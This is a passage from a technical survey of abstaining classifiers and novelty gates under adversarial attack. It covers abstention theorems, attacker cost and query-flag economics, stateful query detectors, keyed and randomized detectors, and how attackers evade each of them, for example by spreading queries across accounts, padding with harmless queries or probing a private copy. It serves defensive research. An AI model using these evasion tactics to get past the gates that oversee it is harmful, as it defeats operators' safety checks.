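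Goldwasser and colleagues' experiment also concerned volume. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters and tested them on batches in which half of the images were ordinary. For the other half, an attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and submitted it 3,000 times, changing a single pixel slightly each time. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, failed under this attack but handled a natural shift, as the skeptics say such gates do. Its error rate was 77% on the attacked batch, compared with 0.02% on ordinary letters and 0.8% when the second half consisted of capital letters instead.

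A simple version of the new method trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, then rejected those it clearly identified as test images. With a suitable threshold, both errors and false alarms were low on both batches. But thousands of near-copies are easy to spot in a batch, and the experiment didn't include an attacker who tried to avoid standing out.

### Where the assumptions fail

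The learner needs a batch before it can decide where to abstain. That suits a service that scans uploaded images once a day, but the driver of a car can't wait for 10,000 more road scenes. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a late analysis can still be useful, for example to remove offensive images that an earlier check let through, though the system has already acted by then. The theorem gives no guarantee for a gate whose score and threshold are fixed in advance, because an attacker who finds one error can repeat it as often as the system allows.

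The bound is useful only if the VC dimension $d$ is small compared with the number of training inputs. With a million inputs and $d=1{,}000$, the bound is about 20%, and for large neural networks $d$ is usually so high that the bound exceeds 100%. Such a network may still do well in practice, as the letter experiment suggests, but the theorem wouldn't explain why.

The proof also assumes that some rule in the class labels every input correctly, before and after the attack. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule errs at a rate of up to $\eta$ on both the training and the test data, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and its false alarm rate both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For example, when $\eta$ is 2%, this bound is 5%.

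Rejectron relies on an optimizer that always finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes on any labeled data set. Neural network training doesn't guarantee this. If the optimizer fails to find a rival classifier, the search stops too early and the errors that rival would have exposed remain. An attacker who knows the optimizer's weaknesses could exploit them.

### Deciding one input at a time

Later work removes the need for a batch. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023), inputs arrive one by one, and before each of them the attacker chooses whether to let an ordinary input through or inject one of their own. The learner predicts or abstains, then sees the correct label. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary. One motivating example is a self-driving car that hands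 control to the driver in unfamiliar weather.

An attacker can force a learner that cannot abstain to make unlimited errors, even when the rule to be learned is very simple. Suppose that inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and that the label changes at an unknown threshold. The attacker can always submit a number in the middle of the range where the threshold may still lie. Whatever the learner predicts, some threshold in that range makes it wrong, and the attacker can repeat this forever.

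A learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can do remarkably well by abstaining. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, measure how much uncertainty remains among the rules that the learner hasn't ruled out. For each new input, the learner works out how much uncertainty would remain after either label. If both amounts are more than three quarters of the current total, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so that a mistake removes at least a quarter of the total. The uncertainty starts at a finite level and can't fall below one, which limits the number of mistakes. Over $T$ inputs, for any chosen $\beta>0$,

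$$
\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\,\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},\qquad
\text{expected false alarms}\le\frac{2T}{\beta}.
$$

For intervals with $T=\beta=10{,}000$, the learner makes at most 64 mistakes and is expected to raise at most two false alarms, no matter how many inputs the attacker injects or how the attacker adapts. Goel and colleagues had earlier proved a weaker bound on mistakes, which grows with $d^2$ instead of $d$. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrected inaccuracies in their proofs and extended the approach to noisy labels, but only for thresholds.

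An operator rarely knows the exact distribution of ordinary inputs. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee that doesn't require knowing it and covers every class of finite VC dimension $d$. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible rates. Over $T$ rounds, a learner can keep mistakes to the order of $T^{\alpha}$ and false alarms to the order of $dT^{1-\alpha}$, for any $0 \le \alpha < 1$. Lowering one bound raises the other, and with the best balance the total grows as $\sqrt{dT}$.

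No learner can avoid this growth, because the attacker can hide the ordinary inputs among several injected streams that look equally ordinary. A learner that predicts on every stream makes mistakes, and one that abstains on every stream raises false alarms on the real stream.

These last guarantees hold against an attacker who fixes every injected input in advance. Their proof reorders the ordinary inputs while leaving the injected ones unchanged. This step fails against an adaptive attacker, whose injections depend on what came before, because reordering the ordinary inputs then changes the injections too. Blanchard and colleagues have a result for adaptive attackers, but only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. With $p$ input dimensions, its bound on false alarms includes a factor of $p^5$, which is 100,000 for ten dimensions. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether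 anything similar holds for every class of finite VC dimension.

The sequential model also makes more lenient assumptions about mistakes and abstentions than a safety operator would. Abstaining on an injected input carries no penalty, so the time the mentor spends on such inputs isn't counted. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Kalai and Kanade that gives every abstention a fixed penalty, but that work again assumes a batch. Mistakes are limited because the learner finds out about each one and learns from it. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch. A wrong guess wastes some computing and soon reveals the right answer. A system that takes a harmful action may be corrected too late or not at all.

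### Is "natural shift only" a theorem?

Part of the skeptics' claim can be proved. If a gate never changes and accepts even one harmful input, an attacker who knows that input can reuse it as often as the system allows. Hein and colleagues also proved that confidence-based detectors have blind spots. Neither result shows that an attacker can find a harmful input that gets past the gate with little effort.

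Researchers have observed that attackers find such inputs with little effort, but only for the detectors tested so far. Tramèr's reduction makes this likely to remain true for small alterations until someone builds much better classifiers, but doesn't prove that it will. For larger alterations, the evidence is entirely experimental.

The claim does not hold for all learners that may abstain. Rejectron limits the errors that an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited computing power can cause, and the sequential learners do so without a batch. They do this by adapting to the attacker's inputs, unlike the image detectors that Borji and others defeated. Adding a Mahalanobis score to an existing network would not give an operator the same guarantee. The gate would have to use a much simpler class of rules and keep learning during the attack, and the operator would have to accept that some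 attacks will succeed and that the attacker can increase the mentor's workload at will.

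## Attacker cost and limits on queries

A detector that some attacks get past can still protect a system if those attacks take more effort than they are worth. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder (1975) called this principle the work factor, which compares the effort of getting around a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds at a terminal would need up to 26 days to try them all, while a computer testing a million guesses a second would finish in under half a second. Researchers who defeat a detector on their own machines can test inputs quickly, like that computer, but an attacker who must send every trial input, or query, to a live service is closer to the person at the terminal.

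Saltzer and Schroeder also saw a weakness in the principle, because many mechanisms fail when an attacker finds a mistake in them, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Query counts for attacks on classifiers have the same problem. They measure how many queries known attacks need, so they set only an upper limit on the number the best attack would need, and a better method can lower that limit. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, report that the first attack to rely only on a classifier's final decisions needed more than 100,000 queries per image. Later attacks needed between a tenth and a thousandth as many.

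### When an attack stops being worthwhile

Suppose that success is worth $G$ to the attacker, who can choose among several routes. Route $i$ costs $C_i$ and succeeds with probability $p_i$. An attacker who weighs costs against gains will stay away only if

$$
C_i>p_i\,G\quad\text{for every route } i .
$$

A gate raises the cost only of attacks that pass through it. Suppose it raises the cost of a successful crafted input from $20 to $1,500, but the attacker can buy a stolen login that bypasses the gate for $50. The cheapest attack then costs only $30 more than it would without the gate.

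Attacks that work repeatedly are harder to deter. If finding the attack costs $F$, and each use costs $u$ and earns $G$, then $n$ uses pay off when $n(G-u)>F$. A search that costs 1,500 dollars adds only 1.50 dollars to each of 1,000 uses. The operator can keep $n$ small by blocking a harmful input and its near-copies as soon as someone reports it. However, someone has to notice the harm first, and the gate won't help because it rated the input as familiar.

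Deterrence also depends on who is attacking. A fraudster who earns a few dollars per success will give up at a cost that a government could easily pay. Fees and bans have no effect on a policy trained against the gate, because it has no account to charge or ban.

### The cost of being flagged

Earlier research counted all queries alike. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that a flagged query is much more expensive than an ordinary one, because it can lead the operator to slow down or close the attacker's account. They write the cost of an attack as

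$$
\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},
$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts the flagged ones, $c_0$ is the base cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of being flagged. If the operator closes an account after $b$ flags and a replacement costs $a$, then $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is about $a/b$.

The experiments mainly targeted an ImageNet classifier, and none involved a novelty gate. A query counted as flagged whenever the classifier still gave the label that the attacker wanted to avoid. Queries to a gate can be counted the same way if each deferral is treated as a flag, although the numbers may differ.

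In every attack they measured, the classifier flagged about half or more of the queries. They then redesigned several attacks so that the classifier would accept more of their queries. The table gives the median number of queries for the original attacks and the change in the version with the fewest flags.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Flagged queries divided by | Unflagged queries multiplied by |
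|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 328 | 244 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 1.6 | 1,419 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 1.8 | 387 |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 7.3 | 352 |

RayS limits how much each pixel can change, while the other attacks in the table limit the change to the image as a whole, so their totals aren't directly comparable.

Suppose an operator closes an account after 10 flagged queries. The original RayS attack, with 244 flags, needs 25 accounts. Across three image tasks, the redesigned version cut the number of flags by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, so it would need 10 to 12 accounts. At 5 dollars per account, the attacker's cost falls from 125 dollars to between 50 and 60. If every account requires a verified company and a signed contract, the attacker may be unable to open even 10. The protection therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to open an account, which is unrelated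 to the detector's quality.

Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. RayS needed 225 queries, of which the service flagged 172. The redesigned attack needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. The altered pictures were visibly different from the originals but still showed the same content. To estimate how many accounts an attacker would need on a social network, they used Meta's published rules from 2023, which barred an account from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. At seven flags per account, RayS needs 25 accounts and the redesigned attack needs 12. This estimate treats a one-day restriction as the loss of the account, so an attacker willing to wait could use fewer.

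Attackers can sometimes reduce flags without making more queries. Another version of RayS cut flags by a factor of 1.8 and made 8% fewer unflagged queries than the original.

### Paying for unflagged queries

The redesigned HopSkipJump attack offers a much worse trade-off. In the table, it draws about 340 fewer flags than the original but makes over 1.1 million more unflagged queries, so it is better for the attacker only if avoiding one flag is worth at least 3,300 extra unflagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that avoiding a flag on social networks is worth between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. For example, an X account could post 2,400 times a day, but they guess it would face suspension after five to ten violations. Because 3,300 falls within their estimated range, it is unclear whether the redesigned attack would be worthwhile on social networks.

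Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, developed attacks that account for the prices of both flagged and unflagged queries. They start from an attack that makes a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If the operator allows 10 flags per account, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts. But if the attacker opens a new account whenever the old one reaches a daily limit of 2,400 posts, the unflagged queries use up about 400. Given the ratio of the two prices, the new attacks choose queries to keep the total cost low. Salmani and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% over earlier methods in some settings.

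The figure of 400 accounts assumes that the attacker wants to finish in about a day. Ten accounts that each make 2,400 posts a day can send a million queries in 42 days, so a daily limit gives the operator about six weeks to notice the attack. A lifetime limit of 2,400 queries per account would force the attacker to open about 400 accounts. An operator also shouldn't rely only on penalties for flagged queries, because an attacker can respond to harsher penalties by making more unflagged queries, unless those also cost money or count toward a limit. The same fees and limits apply to honest customers.

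### Honest users collect flags too

Closing accounts after a fixed number of flags makes sense if honest users rarely get flagged. They may rarely trigger a filter for sexual images, but a novelty gate flags anything unusual. With a false alarm rate of 5%, an honest user collects 10 flags in 200 inputs on average. If accounts close at the tenth flag and flags occur independently, about 3% of honest users would lose their accounts within their first 100 inputs, and more than half within 200. A hospital with an unusual scanner might get flagged so often that it loses its account on the first day.

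The operator could instead look at the share of an account's queries that the gate flags. RayS would stand out, since 74% of its queries were flagged in the ImageNet test. But an attacker can lower that share by adding inputs that the gate is known to accept. To bring the 79 flags in the commercial test down to 5% of all queries, the attacker would need about 1,580 queries instead of 311. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, quote a price of 1.50 dollars per 1,000 queries for Google's image recognition service, so the extra queries would cost less than 2 dollars.

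Deference offers a better way to decide which flags count toward closing an account, because the mentor already looks at every flagged input and can often tell an odd but honest scan from an attempt to cause harm. If only attempts that the mentor judges hostile count, honest users are much less likely to lose their accounts. The mentor may still miss an attack when each query looks harmless on its own. A series of nearly identical queries is more suspicious, but the mentor sees it only if someone keeps a record of earlier queries.

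### Detectors that remember earlier queries

An ordinary novelty detector scores each input separately, but Chen and colleagues built one that compares each new query with earlier ones, because attacks usually involve many small variations on one image. A neural network reduces every image to 256 numbers and is trained to give similar numbers to an image and its rotated, brightened or slightly noisy copies. The detector then computes each new query's average distance to the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account. If that average falls below a threshold, the operator closes the account and clears its history. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order.

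The attacker loses an account with each detection. Two standard attacks fooled the classifier every time, but they triggered 288 and 6,377 detections on average. Chen and colleagues then tried to defeat their own detector by disguising the queries to look less alike. Their most effective disguise succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average. When they replaced the neural network's measure of similarity with a simple pixel comparison, the same attack triggered only 12 detections, so the number of accounts an attacker loses depends largely on how the detector measures similarity.

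The detector's designers also estimated the cost of avoiding detection altogether with a single account. If the detector stores only the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the suspicious ones by sending 10,000 unrelated queries each time detection is near. Doing this 97 times would cost about 1,500 dollars at Google's price, compared with about 20 dollars for an attack on a service with no such detector. If the detector keeps queries for 100 hours, waiting for the history to expire 97 times would take more than a year. These estimates assume that the attacker knows which query would trigger detection, and an attacker who doesn't know would pay more. They are also based on the best attack the designers could find, and a better one would cost less.

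This detector keeps a separate history for each account, so an attacker can spread similar queries over many accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with earlier queries from all users. The system rounds the pixel values so that small changes mostly disappear. It then turns overlapping stretches of the image into hashes, short codes that are practically impossible to reverse, and keeps 50 of them as the image's fingerprint. It flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with an earlier one. A shared history is practical because search time stays about the same as the number of stored fingerprints grows.

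Li, Shan and colleagues tested their detector with five attacks on each of four image tasks, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. It detected every attack before the attack succeeded, usually within two to seven queries, though one slow attack took 19 to 48. When the system refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Opening more accounts doesn't get around a refusal, and an honest user who triggers a false alarm loses one answer instead of an account. In the same tests on CIFAR-10, the detector by Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2% of attack queries, partly because it clears its history after each detection. Attackers who could keep switching accounts succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time.

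A shared history should also make attacks harder to reuse. If an attacker finds a harmful image that works and sends it again, the second copy's fingerprint will match the first's. This protection lasts only until the operator clears the history, which Li, Shan and colleagues suggest doing every day or two to save storage.

Comparing pixels doesn't work for every kind of input. A malware detector may record whether a program calls a particular system function, and an attacker can't change that feature by a tiny amount. Attackers instead add features from harmless programs. In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) found that detectors based mainly on similarity did much worse in this setting. Their own detector combines several signs of an attack across all users' queries, and a separate model learns how much weight to give each sign. One sign is a form of novelty score that measures how badly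 an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its inputs, reproduces each query. They report that the detector reduced successful evasion by more than 80% for Android and Windows malware, and that even an attacker with complete knowledge of the system had little success. These are the designers' own tests, so attacks by an independent team would be better evidence. Adaptive attackers later considerably reduced the protection that detectors based on stored queries provide in general.

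### How false alarms limit detection

A detector that compares queries can catch more attacks by treating less similar queries as related, but it will then flag more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on what such a detector can achieve.

Their simplest model is easiest to follow when each input is a single number. The detector rounds inputs to the nearest whole number and flags a query if an earlier query gave the same result. Each ordinary input comes from a cluster around its own whole number, so a false alarm can happen only when an input strays far enough to round to a different one. Let $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$ be the probability of that. The attacker takes an ordinary input and adds random noise $\delta$. The second query escapes detection if the noise moves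 it across a rounding boundary. This is least likely when the original input sits exactly on a whole number, because the noise must then be larger than $1/2$. The detection rate $\alpha_{\text{det}}$ therefore satisfies

$$
\alpha_{\text{det}}\le 1-(1-\alpha_{\text{fp}})\Pr\!\left(|\delta|>\tfrac12\right).
$$

If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1/2$, the detector can catch at most 70% of these queries at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 68% at 0.1%. Doubling the standard deviation lowers these limits to 41% and 38%. In this example, the attacker's choice of noise affects the limits much more than the operator's choice of false alarm rate. But more noise can also make an attack fail. Chen and colleagues found that one standard attack stopped working when they made its steps large enough to avoid detection.

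Hooda and colleagues extended the result to detectors that use many features, provided that distances between features roughly reflect distances between inputs. The limit then depends on the size of the attacker's noise relative to the average distance between two ordinary inputs. In attacks that make small changes to an image, the noise is usually much smaller than that distance, so the limit is close to 100% and is little help in predicting how well a detector will do. In more informative experiments, they tested Blacklight and a similar detector on large image collections and found that catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms. On ImageNet, both detectors did poorly once the noise exceeded a fairly small size.

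False alarms may also be more common in practice than in tests. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, ran Blacklight on 10,000 small photographs, 4,890 voice commands and 117,577 pictures of landmarks and found no false matches. But those collections consist mostly of separate recordings and photographs. A car's camera produces many nearly identical frames every second, and an honest user may resubmit a document after correcting one line. A detector that flags similar queries is therefore better suited to a service where people upload unrelated images than to a machine that processes continuous video.

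### Attacks prepared out of sight

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers who study evasion hold defenses to a much stricter standard than attacks. They often assume that an attacker already has the model, or can query it without limit, and then dismiss any defense that such an attacker could beat. Real attackers first have to learn about the system, and an operator may notice them doing so.

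Eykholt and colleagues give the example of a published attack on a model that looks for improper access to hospital records. A doctor or nurse hides one request by making a series of others to cover it. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the detection model in full. When the attacker also knew every access request, the attack hid the target request 77% of the time and the covering requests 100% of the time. When the attacker knew only 30% of the requests, those figures fell to 70% and 25%. Even 30% is a generous assumption, since it means knowing about 24,700 requests a week. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe only 140.

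Eykholt and colleagues also tested how well simple detectors that store the last 50 queries catch attacks. Without a detector, all attacks on their CIFAR-10 classifiers succeeded. With one, 51% to 94% of attacks were caught before they succeeded, depending on the attack, the detector and how the classifier was trained. Attackers who mixed in enough harmless queries could avoid detection almost entirely, but they had to guess how many queries the detector stored. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that detection at least slows an attack and gives the operator time to respond.

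That benefit disappears if the attacker can search on a private copy. One of the two attacks in this experiment used internal access, which would usually allow this. Eykholt and colleagues describe incidents that show how attackers can get such a copy. Researchers sent many emails through Proofpoint's spam filter, which attached its scores to the messages, and used the scores to train a copy they could attack in private. Other researchers found that a misconfigured server had exposed source code and credentials belonging to the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which would have let an attacker download information about its model. A limit on queries could have slowed the first group, but it would have been useless against anyone who exploited the Clearview leak.

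It isn't clear how many flags an attacker would trigger while training a copy. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that harmless queries may be enough, while Debenedetti and colleagues expect that the attacker would also need some flagged examples, but neither group measured the number of flags.

### When one success is enough

Storing queries also helps little when the attacker doesn't care which harmful input gets through. Chen and colleagues point out that their classifier was right 92% of the time, so someone looking for any mistake would expect to find one after trying about 13 images, no two of which need to be similar.

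The same reasoning applies to a novelty gate. Suppose that an attacker submits a series of unrelated harmful inputs, that each has an independent probability $m$ of passing, and that the operator closes the account after 10 flags. The chance of at least one success before then is

$$
1-(1-m)^{10}.
$$

The lowest miss rate that Yamada and colleagues reported for unaltered novel images, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, was 32%. At that rate, the attacker succeeds with a single account 98% of the time. At a miss rate of 1%, the chance falls to about 10%, and the attacker needs about 10 accounts on average. A limit on flags is therefore useful only if the detector already catches nearly all unaltered harmful inputs. (These odds also assume that the detector always gives the same answer to the same input. If its answers are partly random, an attacker can retry an input that it has already rejected.)

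Needing ten accounts per success may be enough to make spam unprofitable, but it won't deter someone who needs to succeed only once and expects to gain a great deal. If the operator only closes each account after 10 flags, this attacker can keep opening new ones until an input passes. If the operator instead treats the first 10 flags as a warning and stops the whole attack, for example by sending all inputs from new accounts to the mentor, an attacker facing a 1% miss rate has only about a 10% chance of succeeding first. This works only if the operator recognizes that the flags belong to one attack and responds in time. An attacker who has found a working input on an accurate private copy may never trigger a flag.

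## Secret detectors and randomized detectors

A private copy helps an attacker only if it gives the same answers as the deployed gate. An operator can try to make the two differ by keeping the whole design secret, including the type of detector. The operator can also publish the method and hide only the data used to fit the detector, or a key, a randomly chosen value that the scores depend on. A randomized detector needs no secret, because it makes a new random draw for every query and even someone who knows everything about it can't be sure of the next answer.

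### Secrets that can be replaced

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should stay safe even if it falls into enemy hands, and that its users should be able to change the key whenever they like. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the same idea to computer systems in a principle they called "open design". They argued that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easy to guard, and never on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. They also thought it unrealistic to keep a widely distributed design secret.

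These principles permit secrets as long as the system can recover from losing one. A user can replace a leaked password in a minute. But if an attacker learns that a gate measures Mahalanobis distance in a certain layer, the operator has to build a different gate, and there are few good methods to choose from.

Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) proposed applying Kerckhoffs's principle to detectors of abnormal network traffic by adding a key to an existing detection method. *KIDS*, a keyed intrusion detection system (Mrdovic and Drazenovic, 2010), builds on this idea. It splits the content of each packet into words and learns which words and transitions between words are normal. The key is the set of characters that count as word boundaries. An attacker who knows the method but not the boundaries can't tell which words to imitate. In tests on web traffic, the system detected attacks equally well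 with different keys, so an operator could change the key without weakening the detector.

### When an attack works without the key

The argument for secrecy is that attackers can't compute a score that depends on something they can't see. The main objection is that they may not need to. Let $K$ be the secret key, drawn at random, and let $s_K$ and $t_K$ be the score and threshold it produces. An attacker who knows everything except $K$ can still look for the harmful input that is most likely to pass. Its chance of passing is

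$$
q=\max_{x\in H}\Pr_K\big[s_K(x)\le t_K\big],
$$

where $H$ is again the set of harmful inputs. The key protects the system on the first attempt only if $q$ is small. If almost every key gives a detector that accepts the same crafted input, the attacker can build a substitute with a key of their own, and an attack on the substitute will transfer to the real gate.

Secret training data often fail this test. An attacker can usually collect similar data, and detectors fitted to different samples from the same source tend to agree. Borji's second Mahalanobis detector, fitted on separate data, caught none of the images crafted against the first. An operator needs keys that greatly change the scores of crafted inputs but barely change those of ordinary inputs.

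Hiding some of the features makes a bigger difference. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, trained one classifier on half the available features and a second, hidden classifier on the other half. They used five data sets, including phishing pages, handwritten digits and the mouse movements of people and bots. Attacks developed by querying the visible classifier fooled it 99% of the time and fooled the hidden one 32% to 67% of the time, depending on the data. Leaving out half the features lowered the visible classifier's accuracy by less than five percentage points.

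However, the simulated attackers weren't trying to fool the hidden classifier. An attacker who suspected it existed could try to imitate ordinary inputs in every feature. Sethi and colleagues argue that their scheme is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, because the attacker knows all the features and is only misled about which ones matter. But features make a poor key, because once an attacker learns that the hidden half matters, the operator may have no other informative features to switch to.

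### How answers reveal a key

The hidden classifier in that experiment leaked no information because it never answered a query. A gate, however, must either act or defer, and an attacker who can see which it does learns something about the key each time.

A good cipher doesn't reveal whether a wrong guess at the key is nearly right, so an attacker has to guess the whole key at once. Few detectors have this property. In KIDS, a keyed anomaly detector, each of the 256 possible values of a byte either is or isn't a word boundary, which gives $2^{256}$ possible keys. That is too many to try, but if the detector's responses let an attacker work out one value at a time, 256 tests would be enough. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker who can query KIDS and see its responses can recover the key.

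A similar weakness affected Anagram, a detector that looks for unfamiliar sequences of bytes. Its "randomized" version processes every packet with the same secret mask, so the mask is a key in the sense used here and provides no fresh randomness. *Randomized anagram revisited* reports that an attacker who can submit chosen inputs for a short time can recover the mask. Anyone who knows the mask can evade the detector more easily than if it had no mask, so adding a key can leave a system worse off once the key leaks. The paper also proposes a simple countermeasure.

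To prevent key recovery, an operator has to replace the key before attackers collect enough answers. If recovery takes 2,000 answers under a single key, changing the key after every 1,000 queries would prevent it. The count has to include all users' queries, since an attacker may control many accounts. A busy service would reach 1,000 queries quickly, and a detector like KIDS has to learn a new model of normal traffic for each key, so the operator would probably have to prepare many models in advance.

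A gate's answers can also reveal what its training data look like, whether or not the gate has a key. Sethi and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a detector that, like a strict novelty gate, accepts only inputs close to the legitimate training data. On the mouse-movement data, 88% of attack inputs got past the strict detector, compared with 99% for the classifier. However, 23% of the inputs crafted against the strict detector fell in the region occupied by legitimate data, compared with 1% for the classifier. Attackers facing the strict detector learned to imitate legitimate inputs more closely, which makes their attacks harder to recognize later.

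### Retrying against a random gate

Fresh randomness leaves no key to recover, but it allows an attacker to try again. Suppose that a dangerous input passes with probability 0.1 on each try, independently of earlier tries. With 20 free tries, the chance of at least one success is

$$
1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88 .
$$

If the first flag ends an account's access, each account succeeds with probability 0.1, so the attacker needs ten accounts on average for one success. At 5 dollars per account, a success costs an average of 50 dollars.

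A deterministic detector always gives the same answer to the same input. Suppose it has a secret key and the dangerous input would pass under one key in ten. The table compares the two gates when the attacker keeps submitting this input.

| Outcome | New random draw for each try | One fixed secret key |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 20 free tries | 88% | 10% |
| Average number of successes in 20 free tries | 2 | 2 |
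| At least one success with 20 accounts, each closed at its first flag | 88% | 10% |

An attacker who wants as many successes as possible does equally well on average against the fixed-key gate and the random gate, but one who needs only a single success does much better against the random gate. The fixed key's advantage shrinks when the attacker tries different inputs, because the gate's answers then reveal more about the key.

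The random gate looks better than a deterministic gate that the attacker knows completely. The attacker can use a private copy of the deterministic gate to find an input that passes, then submit it without risking a flag. If the gate instead draws a fresh $K$ for each query, the best input passes with probability $q$, even when the attacker knows exactly how the gate draws $K$. Randomness therefore hinders the attacker when $q$ is well below one and failed attempts have serious consequences for the attacker.

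The operator could also store each flagged input and repeat the verdict if the same input comes back. An attacker can get around this by changing a single pixel, which triggers a new random draw, unless the gate also recognizes near-copies of earlier queries.

### Why experiments on randomness disagree

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who can retry without penalty. If a randomized classifier labels an image correctly with probability $p$, the chance that it is right $N$ times in a row is $p^N$. A classifier that labels an image correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of labeling it correctly on all of 100 tries.

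They tested this on CIFAR-10 with randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The attacker kept submitting the same unaltered image until the label was wrong. A deterministic version, which added the same noise patterns every time, withstood this attack better at every number of copies they tried.

Lucas and colleagues also attacked random and deterministic versions of three defenses with full access to their internals. For smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once they used about five noisy copies. For a defense that cleans images with an energy-based model, the results were nearly identical. The versions differed more for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. The random version labeled 88% of attacked images correctly, compared with 67% for a version with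 a single fixed noise pattern. A version that cycled through three patterns matched the random one. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning, though DiffPure's loss of 21 percentage points with a single pattern is substantial.

In contrast, *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) reports clear gains from randomness. Yang and Chen started with random forests, which classify an input by a vote among many decision trees. In a forest of 100 trees trained to recognize spam, 9 of the 57 features appeared in at least 80 trees, so an attacker could swing the vote by changing those few. Their method gives less weight to such features during training and draws a new set of trees for each input. This cut attackers' success rate from 64% to 35% on spam with four features changed, and from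 95% to 55% on network intrusion data with three features changed.

Part of this gain comes from the training method. Yang and Chen tested a version with the new feature weights but without the random choice of trees. When attackers could change any number of features, this version required about as many changes as the full method on the intrusion data. On the spam data, the random choice added protection.

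The attackers in the two studies also differ. Yang and Chen's attacker changes another feature after every rejection and never submits the same input twice, so the experiment doesn't measure the weakness that Lucas and colleagues found. Lucas and colleagues accept earlier evidence that randomness helps against attackers who use queries to develop their inputs. None of these experiments tested a novelty gate.

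Attackers can partly overcome a randomized classifier by repeating their queries, as an experiment by Sethi and colleagues shows. Their classifier combined the votes of many models and accepted an input with a probability equal to the share of votes in its favor. This randomness lowered attackers' success rate by 22.9% on average. The attackers then sent each exploratory query five times and relied only on those accepted every time, which raised their success rate by 16.7%. Randomness therefore forced attackers to send five times as many exploratory queries but prevented few attacks. The extra queries matter little to an attacker with unlimited free queries, but more if the operator caps them. A detector that stores earlier queries would also easily detect the repeats.

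### Averaging over noise

Averaging over many noisy copies makes a random gate more predictable. Suppose a gate scores several noisy copies of each input and acts only if more than half of them pass. The table shows what happens to two dangerous inputs, one whose noisy copies each have a 40% chance of passing and one whose copies each have a 60% chance.

| Noisy copies per query | 40% input passes on one try | 40% input passes at least once in 20 tries | 60% input passes on one try |
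|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | over 99% | 60% |
| 25 | 15% | 96% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | about a third | 98% |

With more copies, retrying the first input becomes less useful, but the second input passes almost every time. An attacker who can craft an input whose noisy copies usually pass therefore rarely needs to retry. Smoothing protects against repeated attempts by removing most of the randomness from the detector's decision, so any remaining benefit has to come from making such inputs harder to find.

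Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, apply this idea to novelty detection. Their method, ROSS, adds random noise to an image 25 times and computes an existing detector's score for each copy. It then combines the median $m$ of these scores with their typical distance from the median, $v$. ROSS uses higher scores for more familiar inputs, the reverse of the convention used so far. Its score is

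$$
\min(c,m)+\max(0,m-c)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{v}\right),
$$

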